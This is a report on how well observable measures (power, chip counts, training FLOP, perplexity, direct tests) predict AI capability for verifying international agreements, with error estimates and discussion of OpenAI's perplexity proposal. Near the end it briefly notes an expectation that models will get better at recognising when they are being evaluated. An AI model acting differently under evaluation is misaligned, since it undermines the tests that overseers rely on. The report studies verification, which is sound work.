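### Compute-rich developers that lagged

Distillation, smuggling and export controls complicate any comparison between the United States and China. Comparing American companies with one another avoids most of these problems, but training FLOP still predicts capability poorly. All figures below come from Epoch's December 2025 data.

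| Model | Developer | Released | Training FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI, United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, United States | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba, China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
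| GPT-5 | OpenAI, United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

xAI trained Grok 3 with about ten times the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it scored three points lower. At 9 points per tenfold increase, it should have been nine points ahead. The comparison is somewhat unfair to xAI, since Claude's score includes extended reasoning and the tested version of Grok 3 probably didn't use it. Grok 4 did reason, and it still finished below GPT-5, which came out a month later with an estimated eighth of the compute.

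The shortfall is larger against the Chinese models. Grok 4 used about 100 times the training FLOP of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking from the same month, which predicts a lead of 18 points. The measured lead was two points, and the confidence intervals overlap. Benchmark tuning by Alibaba might explain a few of the missing points but is unlikely to explain them all.

Meta had the same problem in April 2025, when Llama 4 Maverick scored about seven points below Alibaba's first Qwen3-235B despite Meta's much larger chip fleet. Meta then rebuilt its AI division, and by late 2026 Tom's Hardware counted it among the Western developers whose models beat the best Chinese one. Meta's chips let it try again, which would have been much harder for a company with a tenth of the compute.

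## Whether the easiest measures to observe predict least

Someone who knew the training FLOP of the leading models of 2025 would still have misjudged the capability of several, and a foreign government usually knows less than that about a rival's models. It can photograph data centers and estimate chip shipments, but it has to infer the rest. If each inference adds error, the easiest measures to observe will also predict capability worst.

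### Who can observe each measure

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten ways of checking compliance by how much cooperation they need. Five are national technical means, which a state can use to observe another without its cooperation: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and reports from insiders. Three require inspections of data centers, chip factories or AI companies. The last two require modifying chips to report their location or what they are doing.

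Power is the easiest measure to observe because a large data center gives off heat that satellites can detect in infrared. A state could hide the data center by building it underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water or placing it inside a power plant. Wasil and colleagues expect energy readings to give only a rough estimate of FLOP, perhaps good enough to catch large violations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that nobody has published how often power monitoring misclassifies other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

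Analysts can estimate chip counts from sales and customs records, but inspectors would have to enter data centers to count the chips exactly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, partly because only a few factories make advanced chips. Trackers could estimate a chip's rough location from the delays when it exchanges signals with several servers. But a well-equipped attacker could extract the chip's secret key and fake its location.

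Only the developer knows a model's training FLOP directly, though a cloud company that rents out the chips can estimate it from its billing records. Those records cover only that company's customers and leave out chips that developers own. Ansari reports that software can recognize AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their work.

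*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes more intrusive methods. Inspectors could tap the network between chips, or put power meters on the racks and check whether the work a company declares accounts for all the computing the meters imply. Trusted machines would repeat part of the declared work to confirm it. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images only a supplement, and they warn that a determined state could probably evade the chip and sensor methods until researchers solve several open problems.

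A direct test requires access to the model, so outsiders can run one only if the developer sells access or lets them in.

| Measure | Who can observe it | When | How well it predicts capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | other states, by satellite | while the site is under construction | sets a ceiling on computing; the rate per megawatt varies 2.3-fold between American and Chinese systems |
| Chip count | trade analysts roughly, inspectors on site exactly | on delivery or installation | sets a ceiling on computing; doesn't show how many chips train the model |
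| Training FLOP | the developer, its cloud provider, or inspectors with logs or sensors | during or after training | about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase with one recipe; errors of 10–18 points between developers in 2025 |
| Direct tests | anyone with enough access to the model | after training | measures capability itself, with intervals 7–8 ECI points wide for leading models |

### A rough calculation of the errors

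The ranges from earlier sections can be used to estimate how much precision an observer loses at each step. The calculation below is an illustration, because some ranges are statistical intervals and others are just the lowest and highest plausible values. The width of each range is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of its high end to its low end.

| Unknown | Range | Factor | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
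| Share of chips in use | 30–100% | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| Allocation, including length of run | 5–50% | 10 | 1.00 |
| Productive share of the run's time | 77–97% | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| Utilization | 15–50% | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| Chip type, for someone who knows only the number of chips | Ascend 910C to GB200 | 3.2 | 0.51 |
| Chip type, for someone who knows only the power | Ascend 910C to GB200 | 2.3 | 0.36 |
| Outside estimate of power | 1.4 times too high or too low | 2.0 | 0.29 |

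The chip factors use 16-bit rates, because the utilization figures do too. If the unknowns are independent, their widths combine as

> combined width = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

For a monitor who has only a satellite estimate of power, the squares sum to 0.27 + 1.00 + 0.01 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.09 = 1.77. The square root is 1.33, so the highest plausible training FLOP is about 21 times the lowest. At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in FLOP, that range covers 12 points.

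Developers' methods also differ. On Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a model built with methods a year behind scores about 7 points lower. The spread seems wider among the six 2025 models compared in the last section. With scores adjusted to the same training FLOP, the three models from January and February span 18 points, and the three from July and August span 16. That comparison singled out developers who did badly with a lot of compute, so the average spread of 17 points is probably too wide for a typical pair. The last two columns of the next table add each spread to the error in FLOP, again by combining squares.

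| What the observer has | Range in training FLOP | In ECI points | With a 7-point spread in methods | With a 17-point spread in methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP from the developer's records | 2× | 3 | 8 | 17 |
| Outside estimate of training FLOP | 5.4× | 7 | 10 | 18 |
| Number and type of chips | 18× | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| Number of chips only | 22× | 12 | 14 | 21 |
| Outside estimate of power | 21× | 12 | 14 | 21 |

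Even records give a range of values because developers count operations by different rules. The factor of 2 comes from the gap between the utilization Huawei published for its Pangu model and the figure that another company's counting rule gives. The factor of 5.4 is Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4.

The results only partly support the claim that the easiest measures to observe predict least. Training FLOP predicts better than either hardware measure, but power, the easiest to observe, does no worse than chip count alone. Including more types of chips and 8-bit rates would widen the ranges to 31× for chip count and 28× for power. Given the 17-point spread in methods, knowing a model's exact training FLOP is almost no better than having only a satellite estimate of power.

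Allocation causes most of the error in the hardware measures. Learning the exact number and type of chips at a site would shrink a monitor's range for training FLOP from 21× to 18×, while learning the allocation instead would shrink it to about 8×.

The errors might not be independent, because an inexperienced operator may leave chips idle, run the others inefficiently and lose time to failures. If all the unknowns moved together, the widths would add, giving a range of 140× for someone who knew the number and type of chips, and about 630×, or 25 ECI points, for someone with only a power estimate.

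Some errors could also offset one another. Many of the chips a developer keeps out of its final run go to experiments that improve its methods, so a low allocation would tend to go with good methods. If the correlation between allocation and quality of methods were −0.5, the total error for power in the 7-point column would fall from 14 points to 11.

### The case for the claim

A simple logical argument supports the claim. If chips affected a model's capability only through its training FLOP, someone who knew the FLOP would learn nothing more about capability from counting chips. This follows from the data-processing inequality in information theory. Likewise, if power mattered only through the chips it runs, power readings would add nothing to an exact inventory of the chips. The argument is valid, but it assumes that chips have no other effect on capability.

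Some of the methods that add capability with the least compute are also hard to detect from outside. Satellite images would not reveal the reasoning training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1, or the training a student model needs to distill a stronger one. A developer's records would list both, but neither would add much to total training FLOP, so a monitor would need to know what kind of training it was.

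No published study appears to compare power, chip count and training FLOP as predictors of capability on one set of models. One obstacle is missing training FLOP figures. Another is that Epoch AI records power and chips by data center but training FLOP by model, and outsiders often don't know which data center trained which model. In this report's only comparison with figures for all three, DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1-405B, chip count and power predicted capability slightly better than training FLOP did. This contradicts the claim that the easiest measures to observe predict least, though one pair of models can't establish a rule.

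### What chips and power reveal that training FLOP doesn't

Data centers take years to plan and build, so outsiders can see growth in computing capacity long before anyone trains a model on it. Epoch AI already projects the 2028 capacity of sites in Nebraska and Inner Mongolia. A developer can change how it allocates its existing computing capacity in a week, but it can't quickly add 300 MW of data center capacity.

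Power and chips also limit training FLOP. A site with GB200 chips running at full speed in FP8 needs at least 1.5 MW to perform 10^26 operations in a year. A monitor can therefore rule out a run of that size at any smaller site with chips no better than the GB200. This limit is much less useful for lower thresholds. A single GB200 rack could in theory perform 1.1 × 10^25 operations in a year, which is above the EU's threshold. At the efficiency DeepSeek reached with V3, the same work would take about six racks and 1 MW, and a site that small would not stand out.

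For a large fleet, the ceiling is too high to use as a forecast, and a government that planned for it would usually prepare for a more capable model than anyone was building. In the earlier example of 100,000 B200s, the ceiling was about 32 times the middle estimate for the largest run. That difference corresponds to about 14 ECI points, or about a year of frontier progress.

A country's total compute may predict its lead better than the FLOP of a single run, because experiments and inference use the same chips. In the comparison between the United States and China, the lead estimated from national shares of compute was close to the measured lead, while the estimate from the largest training runs was more than twice the measured lead. If chips improve models through experiments as well as through the final run, the chip count can add information even when the FLOP is known, so the data-processing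 argument fails.

There is little evidence that the easiest measures to observe predict capability least. The comparison between countries rests on a single pair, whose compute ratio depends heavily on what one counts. Among companies, Meta's record partly supports the claim and partly contradicts it.

Training FLOP is also less useful in practice than the calculation suggests. Ansari notes that the EU, the UK, and the United States under Biden's order all relied on developers to report their own figures, and none set up an independent technical check. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, and about four more years to get it into enough chips.

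Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, conclude that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They point to longer reasoning, synthetic data, and models that developers update so often that it is hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. They still consider training compute the best measure available before a model's release. They recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny rather than to mark a fixed level of capability, because better methods keep lowering the FLOP that a given ability requires. This use requires only that training FLOP separate the leading models from the rest, which is much easier than predicting their scores.

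### Closer monitoring and secrets

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, accepts that training compute is a poor long-term measure of capability but defends it as an early sign of what a rival is doing. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. In his words, it would govern "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself." Daley expects negotiators to change what they monitor as the technology changes, because longer reasoning and better methods weaken the link between training compute and capability.

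Such a warning still has value because a large training run leaves traces before the model exists. Daley thinks both countries might agree to exchange warnings if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that hopes for a decisive lead has little reason to join.

His main argument is that better monitoring could expose sensitive information. To check that a run stayed under the limit, inspectors might ask for an inventory of the chips and data on how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The same data could show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even a series of totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the data and analyze it later with better AI.

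Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement at home use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a test ban and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

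In the calculation above, allocation adds the most to an outside monitor's uncertainty about training FLOP. Developers also want to hide it, because it reveals how they divide their chips between research, training and customers. A monitor could learn the number and type of chips with less intrusion, but this would reduce that uncertainty much less than learning the allocation would.

Daley proposes monitoring that gives inspectors the answer to one question and nothing else, and lets the inspected side check what information left the building. He calls this "filterability" and concedes that nobody has shown it would work against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose analyzing the data confidentially on machines that both sides have vetted, although the hardware for this is still under development. Daley supports his argument with cases from nuclear and biological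 arms control but doesn't estimate how much information any particular measurement would reveal, so the size of the trade-off between accuracy and secrecy is unknown.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that describes a model more directly than hardware counts do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which measures how well they predict text and is the same as the loss in the scaling laws. He argued that rival developers should report the same figure and use it to set safety standards. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training.

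If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of e^−0.99, or about 37%. The table combines scores from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* with one from Microsoft.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What the developer saw |
|---|---|---|---|
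| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | not reported |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | answers to open problems in mathematics |
| The range Pachocki expects next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

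Perplexity has an advantage over training FLOP because it improves when a developer finds better pretraining methods, even if compute stays the same. An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, preferred it to compute alone for this reason, since efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration. Among older and smaller language models, perplexity also predicted behavior better than model size or training compute did.

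Perplexity misses most of what happens after pretraining. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's ECI score rose by about 26 points, to 152 for GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A limit on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Perplexity scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so they may be more informative now, but a developer could always go back to gaining capability through reinforcement learning.

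Pachocki acknowledges this gap and three other weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Companies use different test data, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest score a perfect model could reach. As models approach that floor, he expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in ability. Gundlach and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that the leaders' advantage shrinks near that floor. If Pachocki is right, a limit set close to the floor would need very precise measurement, because a difference of a few hundredths could matter a lot.

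Comparisons between companies also depend on how each splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 800, but one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. The second model would appear to have passed the range Pachocki is worried about without being any better. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the file's length in bytes, and OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that this adjustment is easy.

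Microsoft's score for MAI-2 Base is comparable with OpenAI's because it uses the same tokens and, with OpenAI's permission, the same test data. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this a special case and suggested a score per byte for other companies. Hardly anyone else can check the published numbers. Checking them requires the base model from before further training, which OpenAI doesn't release, and text that no developer has trained on. If OpenAI published its test data, rivals could train on it and lower their scores without improving their models. An independent body could keep secret test data and run the models itself, but it would need the same access as for a direct test. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Zvi doubts it, though OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

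A developer could also get around a perplexity limit by making a model's perplexity worse. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it must be easy to do this while barely harming the model's useful abilities, for example by leaving certain kinds of code out of the training data. Davidmanheim answered that perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone isn't enough. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute because they would slow research, whereas a perplexity limit would let developers keep improving their methods and use them all at once when the limit ended. So someone who wants to slow AI development may have good reason to limit compute even if perplexity predicts capability better.

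### Testing the models directly

Testing a model directly avoids every unknown in the calculation, but test scores also have errors. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, or about 7 points. The interval for GPT-5.2 is 8 points wide. Both are roughly half as wide as the 14-point range for estimates from chips or power, assuming the smaller spread in methods. Testers would also have to agree on how long a model may reason and which tools it may use, and they would have to keep some tests secret because models such as V4-Pro do better on public ones.

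An international inspector would also have to confirm that a country had submitted its real model and not a weaker one. MIRI describes a possible method that uses trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. These could show that the tested model is identical to the one in use without revealing its parameters, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-equipped state. MIRI also considers the science of evaluation immature, because AI abilities are advancing faster than anyone can test them. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being evaluated, which could make testing harder.

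The bigger limitation is that a test can take place only once a model exists, and by then its developer could have copied it or put it to use. Daley makes the same objection to monitoring that detects a forbidden run too late, which he thinks provides information but not a warning. Inspectors also can't test a model they don't know about, so finding an undeclared one would still depend on insiders, intelligence agencies, or evidence of the chips and power used to train it.
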